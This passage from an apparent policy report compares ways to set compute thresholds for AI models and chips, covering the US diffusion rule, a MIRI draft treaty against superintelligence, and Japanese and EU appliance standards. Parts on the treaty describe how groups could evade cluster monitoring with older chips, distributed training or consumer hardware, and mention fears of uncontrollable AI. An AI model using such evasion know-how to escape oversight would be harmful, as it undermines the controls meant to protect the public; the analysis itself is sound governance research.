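As the frontier moves up, a fixed threshold covers another group of runs each year that are smaller relative to the frontier, and each new group is larger than the last. The total number of covered models would accelerate even if every group contained only 5 models, since the yearly additions would be 5, 10, 15 and 20. The acceleration ends once nearly every new model exceeds the threshold. After that, the yearly additions grow only as fast as the number of models trained each year.

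The pegged threshold always covers only the models nearest the frontier, so the number of models it covers depends on how many developers can afford to train them. That number has risen slowly. In Epoch AI's data, the number of notable models trained with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute has grown by 11% a year since 2010, compared with 18% for all notable models with known training compute.

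But the number of models near the frontier may change. Epoch AI's scenarios for 2030 range from 3 such models, if only one or two companies can pay for the largest training runs, to 56, if investment spreads widely. A regulator with a pegged threshold would still have to plan for a considerable change in its workload.

### Comparing the forecast with later counts

Epoch AI made a forecast a month after Kumar and Manning, using the same basic approach but counting only notable models, such as highly cited or widely used ones. Its scenarios differ in how much developers invest, how many models they produce and how many of those are near the frontier.

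| Scenario | Models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | Models above 10^26 by 2030 | Models near the frontier in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | About 10 | 61 | 3 |
| Median | About 30 | 235 | 11 |
| Aggressive | About 80 | 528 | 56 |

If the median total grows at a steady rate between those dates, it reaches about 118 at the end of 2028, in the upper half of Kumar and Manning's range of 45 to 148. The two forecasts rely on much of the same history, so their agreement is only weak evidence that either is right.

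Counts of actual models are a better test, though still an early one. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10^25 and another 22 that might be. Starting from 33, developers would have to add 20 models a year to reach the bottom of Kumar and Manning's range by the end of 2028, and 78 a year to reach the top. They had added about 14 a year since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so reaching the bottom of the range would take only a modest acceleration. The "tens of models" that Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 would put the total well on the way there.

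Later counts may not settle the matter, because companies disclose less than they used to. Epoch AI had precise information for only 9 of the 33 models and could give no figure for 8. For some others it inferred training compute from test scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when the group tried it on models with known training compute. Six models are within 20% of the threshold, so an error of that size could easily misclassify them.

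A fixed threshold can work without public figures because companies know their own training-compute totals. A threshold pegged to the largest training run also requires a reliable figure for that run, which the company that ran it may want to keep secret. A regulator could collect the figures in confidence and publish only the resulting threshold, but if it disclosed the formula, anyone could calculate the size of the largest run from the threshold.

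### The automatic adjustment in the diffusion rule

In January 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually known as the AI diffusion rule, which included an automatic adjustment for AI models. The rule extended chip controls to most of the world and added a control on model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* explains that the new category, 4E091, covered only the most advanced "closed-weight" models, whose developers keep the weights private. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, were exempt.

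The control started at 10^26 training operations. It also left out closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, since a foreign buyer who could download a better model would gain little from the closed one. If officials compared models by training compute, the unit of the rule's own threshold, the cutoff at any time was

cutoff = the larger of 10^26 and the training compute of the largest open-weight model

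The adjustment would have had no effect at first. The largest open-weight model in Epoch AI's data when the rule came out was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, or 38% of the starting cutoff. If xAI had published the weights of Grok-3, which Epoch AI puts at 4.6 × 10^26, the cutoff would have risen 4.6-fold that day. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at an estimated 1.5 × 10^26, would then have been exempt from the control.

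This index could only rise, which matched reality because nobody can withdraw weights that people around the world have already copied. The SCALE Act also bars lowering its chip limit, although that rule can keep the limit above what China actually makes. However, any company able to train a very large model could raise the index's cutoff for all its competitors by publishing one. A Chinese company or a state that wanted American models released from control could do the same.

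Training compute was also a poor way to compare models. DeepSeek's V3 does not appear on Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP, although it did better than Llama 3.1 405B on many standard tests. Its release would not have changed an index based on compute. Officials could have compared capabilities instead, but they would have had to choose the tests, and developers could not have known before training whether the control would apply to them.

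None of this was ever tried. According to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), the rule took effect on January 13, 2025, but companies did not have to comply until May 15. On May 13, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The formal repeal came in November 2026. It removed both the control on weights and the adjustment, even though most criticism of the rule concerned its limits on chip exports to friendly countries.

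The government did not replace it with another public threshold. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for reviewing AI models but did not publish it. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reports that the framework excludes open-weight models. Because the text is unpublished, outsiders cannot tell whether it also excludes closed models that are weaker than the open ones.

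### What applies to chips

Kumar and Manning's explanation of why counts accelerate applies to any product whose best versions keep improving and are outnumbered by weaker ones, including chips. A regulator of models worries about having to supervise hundreds of them, each perhaps from a different developer. By contrast, a few companies design most AI chips, so even a very low cutoff would cover a manageable number of designs. But one newly covered design may be a gaming card that sells in the millions.

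The figures for chip cutoffs do not apply to training-compute thresholds either. Frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, so a threshold kept at a tenth of it would pass the level of today's largest model in 17 months. A chip cutoff indexed the same way would take about five years to pass today's flagship chip.

Manufacturers, however, need far more notice than model developers. A developer can decide the size of a training run shortly before it starts. If the run takes three months, the frontier grows by a factor of about 1.5, so a threshold announced at the start keeps two thirds of its relative height. A chip cutoff announced three years before the first sale, to leave time for design, keeps only a quarter. An index is therefore harder to use for chips because, although they improve more slowly per year, their frontier moves further in the time it takes to make the product.

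A model's training compute stays the same after training unless someone trains it further, so the law can classify the model once. A manufacturer may sell the same chip design for years, so an indexed cutoff can change a product's status while it is still in production. Lawmakers could avoid this by classifying each design when it first goes on sale, but obligations would then accumulate. For example, if 15 new AI models met a threshold each year and stayed covered permanently, 60 would be covered after four years. If coverage ended after 17 months, about 21 would be covered at any time.

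The diffusion rule's adjustment has no close equivalent in hardware. Once a model is published, people anywhere can copy it at almost no cost, whereas a single excellent chip from Huawei would supply only one buyer. A cutoff pegged to a rival's chips therefore also needs a test of quantity, like the one in the SCALE Act.

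## Draft treaties that set an absolute limit on computing power

Officials and legislators have mostly argued about how quickly a cutoff should rise. Some researchers who fear a catastrophe from advanced AI want a limit on computing power that does not rise as hardware improves and may have to be lowered. They have written it into draft treaties because a national law would leave developers in other countries free to continue.

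The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

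Proponents of such a treaty acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist yet. Hsiao (2026), in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*, reports that in September 2026 President Trump rejected an industry proposal to slow the most advanced AI, on the grounds that America had to stay ahead of China. The executive who made the proposal conceded that a verifiable limit between the two countries might not be achievable.

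### The limits in the MIRI draft

The draft measures hardware in H100-equivalents and puts the speed of one H100 at 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or a TPP of 15,824.

The main hardware limit applies to a "covered chip cluster", a set of AI chips with a total speed of more than 16 H100-equivalents or a total memory of more than 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s. Chips count together if they are in the same place, if the connections between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they share work over a network. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would have to move its covered clusters into declared facilities and let inspectors monitor them.

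Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. The table shows how many chips of one kind it takes to exceed each limit, and the lower number applies.

| Chip | TPP | Memory (gigabytes) | Chips needed to exceed the speed limit | Chips needed to exceed the memory limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 4,992 | 80 | 51 | 17 |
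| H100 (2022) | 15,824 | 80 | 17 | 17 |
| H200 (2023) | 15,824 | 141 | 17 | 10 |
| Rubin (2026) | 140,000 | 288 | 2 | 5 |
| RTX 5090 (2025) | 6,704 | 32 | 38 | 41 |

The memory limit covers older chips that the speed limit would miss. Seventeen A100s are about as fast as five H100s, but they would still count as a covered cluster. The draft also has no exemption for chips that aren't designed for data centres. Its definition of an AI chip can include hardware that buyers can repurpose for AI, so 38 top gaming cards in one room would probably be covered.

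Buyers can avoid a cutoff on individual chips by choosing slower ones, but that does not work against a limit on total computing power. However, because that limit is fixed, it allows fewer chips as they get faster. If the TPP of the best chip doubles every 1.5 years, a single flagship chip will exceed the limit during 2028.

The draft also limits training:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 operations.
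- Nobody may use more than 10^23 operations to train an existing model further.
- Any training run above 10^22 operations needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors.

The hardware limit makes these training limits easier to enforce. The drafters calculate that 16 H100s running at half their maximum 8-bit speed would need about a week to reach the lowest limit, 10^22 operations, and two years to reach the highest, 10^24. A group with an unmonitored cluster of that size would therefore have to stay hidden for two years to reach the highest limit.

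The draft bans training that uses 10^24 floating-point operations or more, a tenth of the European Union's threshold for systemic risk. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed that level by mid-2025. People could keep using them, but no developer could train another model with that much computation without a special exemption.

In a post about the training limits, MIRI explains that nobody knows how much computing a superintelligence would need. MIRI would rather limit what models can do, but developers can measure that only after training a model, when it may be too late. It therefore set the limit below the computing used to train the best models of 2025, since it did not consider those models dangerous. This left some margin for algorithms to improve during the one to two years MIRI expected before a treaty took effect.

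### Who could change the limits

A new inspectorate, the Coalition Technical Body, would propose changes to the limits. It would also test models trained within those limits to see whether the same amount of computing had begun to produce more capable AI. An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would oversee the body, and either country could veto a change.

In an emergency, the head of the inspectorate could immediately change the training limits or the cluster size, but only if inaction would pose a security risk. In practice, this means the power would be used to lower the limits. Any change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

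The draft's commentary suggests that the cluster limit might have to fall to 8 H100-equivalents, though the draft does not state which way the limits should move in ordinary revisions. The drafters present the council's veto as protection against pressure to relax the rules, but it would also obstruct a lasting reduction. If inspectors found that 10^24 operations had become dangerous and one of the two countries disagreed, the old limit would return after thirty days. The draft would serve its purpose better if an emergency reduction stayed in force until both countries agreed to reverse it.

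The council would also hold a review conference every three years, though the drafters think this interval may be too long. In his essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre is more explicit about which way the limit would change. He proposes that an international agency could lower the limit on computing to compensate for better algorithms.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers when such a limit could rise again. None of the arms-control and environmental treaties Finke surveyed sets conditions for ending the treaty because it has succeeded. A simple expiry date would be easy to verify, but developers who expected the limit to lapse could spend the last months preparing for a burst of training. Finke instead recommends a fixed period, after which an organisation set up at the start would specify the conditions for safe development.

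### The argument against releasing older chips

The draft limits rest on an argument that also applies to cutoffs for individual chips:

1. The danger depends on what people can do with a given amount of computing power, not on how their chips rank against newer ones.
2. Better algorithms let people do more with the same chip each year.
3. Many older chips together can match a smaller number of new ones.
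4. A chip that drops below a frontier-pegged cutoff is therefore at least as useful for dangerous work as it was before.

Within months, for example, an H100 would drop below a cutoff set at a tenth of the frontier, but it would still perform 989 trillion operations per second.

### How quickly algorithms improve

Algorithmic efficiency is the performance a developer gets from a given amount of computing. Researchers usually measure its growth by how much the computing needed to reach the same level of ability falls each year.

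Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI performance falls by a factor of three each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines models' test results with data on their training and release dates. Its central estimate is a factor of about six a year, and a second method gives about nine, with a range from 3 to 40. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60.

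All these figures exceed the 1.6-fold yearly growth in chip performance. If the computing needed fell threefold each year from 2022 to 2026, one H100 in 2026 could do what took 81 in 2022. Over the same four years, the H100 went from being the best chip on the market to having 11% of Rubin's TPP.

Efficiency gains from new methods may be much smaller for people with little computing power. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measured these gains for language models at different scales. The total gain was only about eightfold for models as good as a transformer, today's standard design, trained with 10^15 operations. An earlier estimate for a decade of progress was 22,000-fold. At 2023 computing levels, most of the gain came from the switch to the transformer and one later change in how developers divide computing between model size and data.

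This weakens the claim that every chip owner benefits equally from better algorithms. It is less reassuring about the clusters in the MIRI draft. One H100 can perform 10^15 operations in about a second, and an unmonitored cluster of 16 can complete a training run ten million times larger than that in a week. It is also hard to lower a limit on a steady schedule when progress is concentrated in a few inventions. Scher and colleagues note that the transformer alone equaled about two years of average progress, and that the next such jump might come with little warning.

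### The cost of using old chips in bulk

Developers can exceed the draft's training limit without the newest hardware. DeepSeek trained V3 on only 2,048 H800s, and Scher and colleagues estimate that the training took 3 × 10^24 operations, three times the limit.

Older chips use more electricity for the same work. NVIDIA rates the A100 at 400 watts, the H100 at 700 and the B200 at about 1,000. The table shows what it would take to match the TPP of 1,000 B200s.

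| Chip | Number needed | Power for the chips alone |
|---|---|---|
| B200 | 1,000 | 1.0 megawatts |
| H100 | 2,274 | 1.6 megawatts |
| A100 | 7,212 | 2.9 megawatts |

The extra power costs little. An H100 running all year uses about 6,100 kilowatt-hours, which costs $610 at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. That is 2% of the chip's 2025 price, or 4% if cooling and other equipment double the consumption. For a secret project, the larger drawback may be that drawing more power makes a data centre easier to find. The drafters ban research into more efficient chips partly for this reason.

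Networking is a more serious obstacle. A developer who replaces 1,000 chips with 7,000 needs more connections and may lose more time waiting for data to move between chips. According to Scher and colleagues, training needs much more bandwidth than running a finished model. Inspectors could therefore connect chips with cables that are fast enough to run existing models but too slow to train large new ones.

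New methods may weaken this barrier by letting developers train one model across many small clusters. Barnett suggests governments could respond by capping the memory of unmonitored clusters, reducing their permitted size, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. A lower size limit would make monitoring more intrusive, and a skilled adversary might disguise the traffic.

Running a finished model is much easier to divide among old chips than training one, since each small group of chips can serve different users. Barnett notes that a model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips for training but only a few to run. The best openly published models take up about 1,000 gigabytes, so one would fit in the memory of 16 H100s, and the draft does not monitor groups of that size. The draft therefore depends on stopping a dangerous model before anyone trains it.

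### The case for watching the largest developers

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, agree that dangerous abilities become cheaper to reproduce, but their analysis gives a reason to concentrate on the leaders. They express a model's performance p as a function of the money i that its developer spends on computing:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

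The function f_h converts money into operations and improves as hardware gets cheaper. The function f_a converts operations into performance and improves as algorithms get better. Progress in either lowers the cost of reaching a given performance (the "access effect") and raises the performance a given budget can achieve (the "performance effect"). As an example of the access effect, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

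If a large company, a smaller company and an individual each keep their spending constant as efficiency improves, the large company reaches a new ability first, then the smaller company and eventually the individual. By then the large company has moved further ahead. Dangerous abilities are therefore likely to appear first among the developers with the most computing power. Pilz and colleagues conclude that supervising these developers can address the most severe risks, "at least for a time".

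They also challenge the claim that a model's danger does not depend on how it ranks against other models. If the leading developers use better models to find and repair software flaws, an older model becomes less useful to a hacker. But stronger models may not provide the same defence in biology, where they might not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker one. They would also be little help if they were themselves uncontrollable, which is the drafters' main fear.

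A chip cutoff pegged to the frontier would apply this advice poorly. Pilz and colleagues are concerned with a developer's total computing power, and a company with 100,000 H100s still has a great deal of it after faster chips come out. Regulators who want to watch the leading developers should look for the largest clusters and include older chips when measuring them.

A treaty limit would also remove the leaders' head start. MIRI puts the cost of training with 10^24 operations at around a million dollars, so under the draft the richest company could not legally train a larger model than a start-up with a million dollars. Pilz and colleagues expect smaller developers to catch up when the leaders reach a natural ceiling on performance, and a legal ceiling on training would probably have a similar effect. They also warn that in a long pause, the access effect would let more and more groups build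 dangerous models. Monitoring the leaders gives early warning of a new danger but does little to stop it from spreading later.

### When a falling limit reaches ordinary computers

If algorithms keep improving, the size limit for unmonitored clusters has to fall at the same rate to give the same protection. Meanwhile, ordinary hardware gets faster. The next table starts from the RTX 5090, at 0.42 H100-equivalents, and assumes that top gaming cards keep doubling in speed every 2.8 years, their recent rate.

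| Yearly fall in computing needed | Cluster limit after three years (H100-equivalents) | Time until one top gaming card exceeds the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.0 | 3.9 years |
| 3 times | 0.6 | 2.7 years |
| 6 times | 0.07 | 1.8 years |
| 9 times | 0.02 | 1.5 years |

At three of these four rates, a single gaming card would exceed the limit before the treaty's first review conference. If efficiency gains are smaller at small scales, one card would become dangerous later than the table shows, but the limit would still fall towards the computing power of equipment that millions of people own.

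Enforcement would fail well before that. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips, and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. MIRI concedes that even the starting limit of 16 H100s is probably too low to monitor reliably.

Other work on verification does not yet fill this gap. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) analyses ways to track chips under an international agreement, but it covers only specialised AI chips and leaves open whether people could use consumer hardware to break the rules. Barnett thinks governing AI through computing power would probably become infeasible once someone could train a dangerous model on a single consumer graphics card.

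The drafters want to stop the progress that would force the limit down, so their treaty would restrict research into more efficient training, training across scattered clusters, and better AI chips. If this worked, the limits could stay roughly where they started. The frontier of chip performance would also stop moving, so a fixed cutoff and one pegged to the frontier would cover the same chips. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but prefer them to monitoring home computers, which they doubt is possible and think would be wrong.

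The drafters argue that governments could enforce the restrictions on research because few people do it. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. Inspectors could interview researchers, track their job changes and protect whistleblowers. But millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI, and the drafters admit that a few researchers with ordinary computers might escape notice. Barnett adds that limits on human researchers would be far less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves.

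Without the research restrictions, the treaty would be much weaker. Finke points out that a limit on training alone would not pause AI, because better data and algorithms would continue to improve models trained below the limit. Barnett thinks some restrictions on research would probably be necessary to hold back progress for more than a few months.

Growth in computing power would cause problems even if algorithms did not improve. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between rival countries to pause the most advanced AI. As computing power grows, a secret project can reach the level at which AI was paused sooner, which leaves the other country less time to respond. In the paper's numerical example, cooperation can last for 18.9 months, or for 25.5 months if the countries also carry out matching, verified safety research, and for 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much.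 These figures depend on the example's assumptions, but all are shorter than the three years between the MIRI draft's review conferences. The draft would slow the growth in computing power by restricting chip research and allowing the council to cap the number of AI chips made each year.

Secure governance features on chips could make a low limit easier to enforce, because inspectors could monitor the chips without moving them into declared facilities. Scher and colleagues expect features that can withstand covert tampering by a state to take another two to five years to develop. They think governments could then add the features to existing chips within one or two years, if the locations of those chips were already known. If an indexed cutoff had released older chips from location checks, inspectors would first have to find them.

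## Energy-efficiency standards that follow the best products

No government has yet tied a cutoff for AI chips to the best chip on sale, but regulators of household appliances have used moving standards for decades. Japan's Top Runner programme bases future efficiency targets on the most efficient product on the market. The European Union's energy label grades appliances in fixed classes, which officials redraw when too many products reach the top ones. Both systems give manufacturers notice, and economists have studied how manufacturers respond.

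### How Japan sets a target

Japan's first efficiency standards, under a 1979 law, covered refrigerators, air conditioners and cars. Officials based them largely on what manufacturers said was possible. *The Top Runner policy concept* (Nordqvist, 2007) reports that by the 1990s new models had stopped improving much. Parliament changed the law in 1998, and the new programme grew from 11 products to 31 by 2015.

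The Agency for Natural Resources and Energy's *Top Runner Program* (2015) describes how Japan sets its targets. A working group that includes manufacturers, academics and consumers collects the measured efficiency of every product on sale in a category. It sets the target at the best result plus the improvement it expects before the target year. According to *Japan-Top runner-Room AC,Split AC*, an entry in the International Energy Agency's policy database, the 2010 target for room air conditioners below 4 kilowatts was 3 to 4% above the best product of 2005. Setting a target and putting it into law generally takes about a year and a half.

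When it sets a target, the working group leaves out "specialty goods", such as custom-made products, products that a company probably sells at a loss to improve its image, and products that rely on a rare technology with an uncertain future. Otherwise the target could be based on one unusual model that no other company could match.

Manufacturers then have three to ten years to meet the target, depending on how long the product takes to develop and how much they must invest. A company complies if its models meet the target on average, weighted by the number of units shipped. Suppose the target is 100 kilowatt-hours a year. A company that ships 60 appliances that use 90 kilowatt-hours and 40 that use 115 has an average of 100, so it complies and can keep selling the less efficient model. Nordqvist found that companies had hardly used this freedom by 2007, because they withdrew their less efficient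 models before the target year.

Soon after the target year, the agency asks each company how many units it shipped and how efficient they were. If a large company falls far short, the minister can recommend improvements, then publicise the recommendation, then order the company to comply. *Top Runner Approach for home appliances and equipment in Japan* (Kim, 2025) puts the maximum fine at a million yen. That is trivial for a large manufacturer, so publicity is the main threat. Nordqvist knew of no company that had missed a target, although a few had left the market as one approached.

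A target stays in force after its target year until a new one replaces it. For example, the car target for fiscal 2020 applies every year until fiscal 2029, according to Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). If manufacturers reach a target early, officials can start setting the next one before the target year, and have done so.

A Top Runner target therefore reflects the best products only when officials set it, and stays fixed after that. In 2005 Greenpeace proposed a more automatic version for Germany. Officials would have recalculated a five-grade scale every year, and five years later each manufacturer's products would have had to meet the lower limit of the top grade on average. Nordqvist thought this would give the regulator much more work, since a new obligation would start every year for every product. The proposal would also have removed the negotiation that lets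 Japanese officials allow for differences between technologies.

### What the targets achieved

The table compares the improvement that officials expected with what manufacturers achieved. The first-round results come from the Energy Conservation Center, Japan (ECCJ 2006), and the others from Kim.

| Product | Fiscal years | Expected | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Televisions | 1997–2003 | 16.4% | 25.7% |
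| Televisions | 2008–2012 | 37.0% | 60.6% |
| Refrigerators | 1998–2004 | 30.5% | 55.2% |
| Refrigerators | 2005–2010 | 21.0% | 43.0% |
| Air conditioners | 1997–2004 | 66.1% | 67.8% |
| Small wall-mounted air conditioners | 2005–2010 | 22.4% | 16.3% |
| Passenger cars | 1995–2010 | 22.8% | 48.8% |

For refrigerators and televisions, the percentage is the fall in yearly electricity use. bigEE, an online guide to energy efficiency in buildings, reports that the average refrigerator's use fell from 572 to 326 kilowatt-hours a year in the second period. For cars, the percentage is the rise in kilometres per litre, so 48.8% means about a third less fuel for the same distance. Small air conditioners did not exceed expectations, although Kim's presentation describes every product group as doing so.

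These figures do not show how much manufacturers would have improved their products without a target. The best evidence on that comes from cars. Kainou (2007), in *Why Do Top Runner Energy Efficiency Standard Regulations Result in Large Positive or Negative Costs?*, points out that in the 1990s, when no standard was in force, the fuel economy of Japanese cars got worse despite high petrol taxes. He thinks manufacturers were afraid to invest in efficiency because buyers might prefer a rival's roomier car. A target that applied to every company reduced this risk.

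Kainou also estimated that buyers of cars, refrigerators and air conditioners saved more on energy than manufacturers spent on meeting the targets. For personal computers and microwave ovens, the estimated costs exceeded the savings by around 100,000 yen for each tonne of carbon dioxide avoided. Kainou's explanation is that nobody can tell how hard a target will be until engineers have tried to meet it.

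### Whether manufacturers hold back their best products

If the best product on sale determines the next target, a company has a reason to delay selling a more efficient one. Economists call this the ratchet effect. But a company might also want a strict target if its rivals would find it harder to meet. *Ratcheting, Competition, and the Diffusion of Technological Change* (Amano and Ohashi, 2018) investigates which motive was stronger among Japanese television makers.

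Officials set the television target around February 2009, and it took effect in April 2012. Amano and Ohashi studied 854 models on sale between April 2008 and March 2012, focusing on six companies that sold 97% of Japan's televisions. The efficiency of the best new models jumped around February 2009, just as it became too late for a better model to raise the target. The jump appeared among full-HD sets, which were newer and more expensive, but not among lower-resolution sets.

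Since a new technology could also have caused the jump, Amano and Ohashi built an economic model of the market. They estimated what buyers would pay for efficiency and what each company spent to design and make its sets, then simulated profits under different targets. They found that no company had a reason to push the target up. A target 10% stricter would have cost the makers of the most efficient sets an average of $6.4 million a year each in a typical full-HD category and $19.1 million in a lower-resolution one. These makers would have lost a little even if the stricter target had applied only to their rivals, because the rivals would have responded with efficient sets at fairly low prices.

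In the simulations, all makers of full-HD sets offered less efficient models before February 2009 than they would have without the programme. Makers of lower-resolution sets did not hold back their best models. Their technology was mature and cheap, so they earned more by selling those models immediately.

The result covers one product in one round of targets and depends on the model's assumptions, including that companies knew the target a year before the official announcement. It is still fairly good evidence, because the simulations and the timing of the jump agree. It also casts doubt on part of the programme's record, because the 60.6% improvement in televisions is measured from fiscal 2008, when manufacturers were apparently holding back. Some of that gain was probably improvement they had postponed.

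*On dynamic standards for energy efficiency in differentiated duopoly* (Michaelis and Ziesemer, 2015) models a theoretical market in which two companies compete over two periods, and the efficiency of the better product in the first period becomes the minimum standard in the second. The next table shows results calculated from the paper's equations for buyers who, on average, value future energy costs correctly. Efficiency is measured on an arbitrary scale, where the two products score 7 and 1 without regulation.

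| | Better product | Weaker product | Average of units sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| No standard, either period | 7 | 1 | 4.0 |
| With the standard, first period | 4 | 0 | 2.7 |
| With the standard, second period | 8 | 4 | 5.3 |

Average efficiency over both periods is 4.0, the same as without a standard, so the standard saves no energy, although an official who compared the two periods would conclude that it had doubled average efficiency. Buyers still gain, because the products become more alike and the companies have to compete harder on price. The model leaves out technological progress, so it cannot show whether a target speeds up research. Michaelis and Ziesemer note that manufacturers met some real targets, such as the one for fluorescent lighting, well ahead of time. That fits their theory, but the targets may just have been easy to meet.

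### The European energy label

The EU energy label grades appliances from A (most efficient) to G (least efficient). The limits of each class are fixed, so appliances moved up the scale as they improved. The EU at first responded by adding classes above A. Refrigerators got A+ and A++ in 2003, and a 2010 law allowed A+++. According to the European Commission, about two thirds of the refrigerators and washing machines sold in 2006 were in class A, and more than 90% of those sold in 2017 were in A+, A++ or A+++.

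Separate minimum standards made the crowding worse. From July 2012, manufacturers could no longer bring ordinary refrigerators below A+ onto the market. A+ was then the lowest grade allowed, but a buyer could still think it meant better than A, the original top grade.

The extra classes also seem to have weakened the label's influence on buyers. For *Dynamic Adjustment of Eco-labeling Schemes and Consumer Choice*, Heinzle and Wüstenhagen (2012) asked German consumers to choose between hypothetical televisions. They gave energy efficiency less weight when the label used A+ and higher classes than when it ran from A to G. The difference between A+++ and A+ apparently looked smaller to them than that between A and C.

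The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/1369* (2017) brought back the A to G scale. Shops began to display the new labels for refrigerators, dishwashers, washing machines and televisions on March 1, 2021, and for lamps that September. Manufacturers had to supply the new labels four months in advance, and shops had 14 working days to replace the old ones. An unchanged appliance could drop from A+++ to B or lower.

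The regulation also sets conditions for the next rescaling. The Commission must review a label if it expects further technical progress and estimates that either

- 30% of the units sold in the EU are in class A
- 50% are in classes A and B together

A new scale is supposed to last, so no product should be in class A when the scale is introduced, and officials should expect at least ten years to pass before most models reach that class. If a technology is likely to improve faster, they must leave class B empty as well.

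These triggers depend on how many products have reached the top classes, so unlike a review scheduled every few years, the review comes sooner if products improve quickly and later if they improve slowly. But the Commission still has to make the estimate, study the market and adopt a new law for each product. Siderius, who measured how long the EU takes to prepare such laws, argues that the delays and the uncertainty about timing make it harder to save energy on time.

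Manufacturers quickly produced appliances for the empty top class, at least in some product groups. Class A washing machines were on sale within months of the change. Companies including Samsung and LG now advertise machines that use 10% or 40% less energy than the class A limit, although the label has no class above A.

### Why chip makers would respond differently

Appliance makers want buyers to see that their products are efficient. Amano and Ohashi estimated that Japanese households would pay $157 to $260 more for a television that scored ten percentage points higher on efficiency, although it would save only about $74 in electricity over ten years. Part of the difference probably reflects other features of the efficient sets. Houde (2013) found in *Bunching with the Stars* that American appliance makers design many products to just meet the requirement for ENERGY STAR, a voluntary efficiency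 label, and charge more for the certified models.

A performance cutoff above which chips must include governance features has the opposite effect. The features cost money and few customers want them, so manufacturers would design chips to fall just below the cutoff, as NVIDIA did with the H20 under the export limits.

A frontier-pegged cutoff also reverses the ratchet effect. Under Top Runner, a better flagship makes its maker's next target stricter, but under this cutoff it frees the maker's older chips from the duty. The flagship is covered in any case, so its maker loses nothing by announcing the highest speed it can justify. The television makers' delays are therefore little reason to expect chip companies to hold back their best chips. A company is more likely to try to raise the cutoff by building a few very fast chips for show, or by quoting speeds in a number format that hardly anyone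 uses. Excluding specialty goods, as Japan does, would be a sensible protection against this, as would counting a chip towards the frontier only after its maker has sold a certain number.

Averaging over a company's sales would not work for governance features either. An efficient refrigerator makes up for an inefficient one because total electricity use is what matters. But if a company sold some chips with location verification and some without, smugglers would buy the ones without.

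### What several years' notice would mean for chips

Appliances also improve much more slowly than AI chips. The next table converts the Japanese results into yearly rates and shows how much products would improve over lead times of three, five and ten years if each rate continued. A refrigerator that does the same work with 43% less electricity counts as 1.75 times as efficient. The appliance rates are for the average product sold, because comparable figures for the best products are not available. The chip rate assumes a doubling every 1.5 years.

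| Product | Improvement per year | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger cars (1995–2010) | 3% | 1.1 times | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |
| Small air conditioners (2005–2010) | 3% | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Refrigerators (2005–2010) | 12% | 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.1 times |
| Televisions (2008–2012) | 26% | 2.0 times | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| Best AI chips | 59% | 4.0 times | 10 times | 102 times |

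Japanese officials can give air conditioner makers five years' notice of a new standard because the best product will not improve much in that time. If a chip cutoff were announced five years ahead, it would be only a tenth as high as intended, relative to the best chips, when it took effect.

A target that lags behind the market also does less harm for appliances than for chips. If refrigerators improve faster than officials expected, the target becomes easy to meet and the country saves less energy than it could have. If chips improve faster than expected, the cutoff starts to cover products that officials meant to exempt, and manufacturers have to add features to them.

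Officials could allow for growth, as Japan does when it adds expected progress to the best product's efficiency. Suppose they want a cutoff at one tenth of the frontier in three years, the shortest notice under Top Runner. Rubin's TPP is 140,000, so they would expect the frontier to quadruple to 560,000 and announce a cutoff of 56,000. The H100 and the B200 are below that, so the rule would never apply to them. It would cover Rubin for only about two years before the rising cutoff passed it.

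The cutoff of 56,000 would take effect at 7% of the frontier if chip performance doubled every 1.2 years instead, and at 16% if it doubled every 2.3 years. Japanese officials underestimated progress even with refrigerators. They expected average electricity use to fall to about 452 kilowatt-hours a year by 2010, but it fell to 326.

A scale like the European label would go out of date just as quickly. On the refrigerator scale introduced in 2021, a model on the border between F and G has to cut its energy use by about two thirds to reach class A. At the rate Japanese refrigerators improved from 2005 to 2010, that would take ten years, which is also the intended life of the scale. The best AI chips would improve that much in about two and a half years. By the time the Commission noticed that the top class was full and adopted a new law, the new scale might be nearly full as well.

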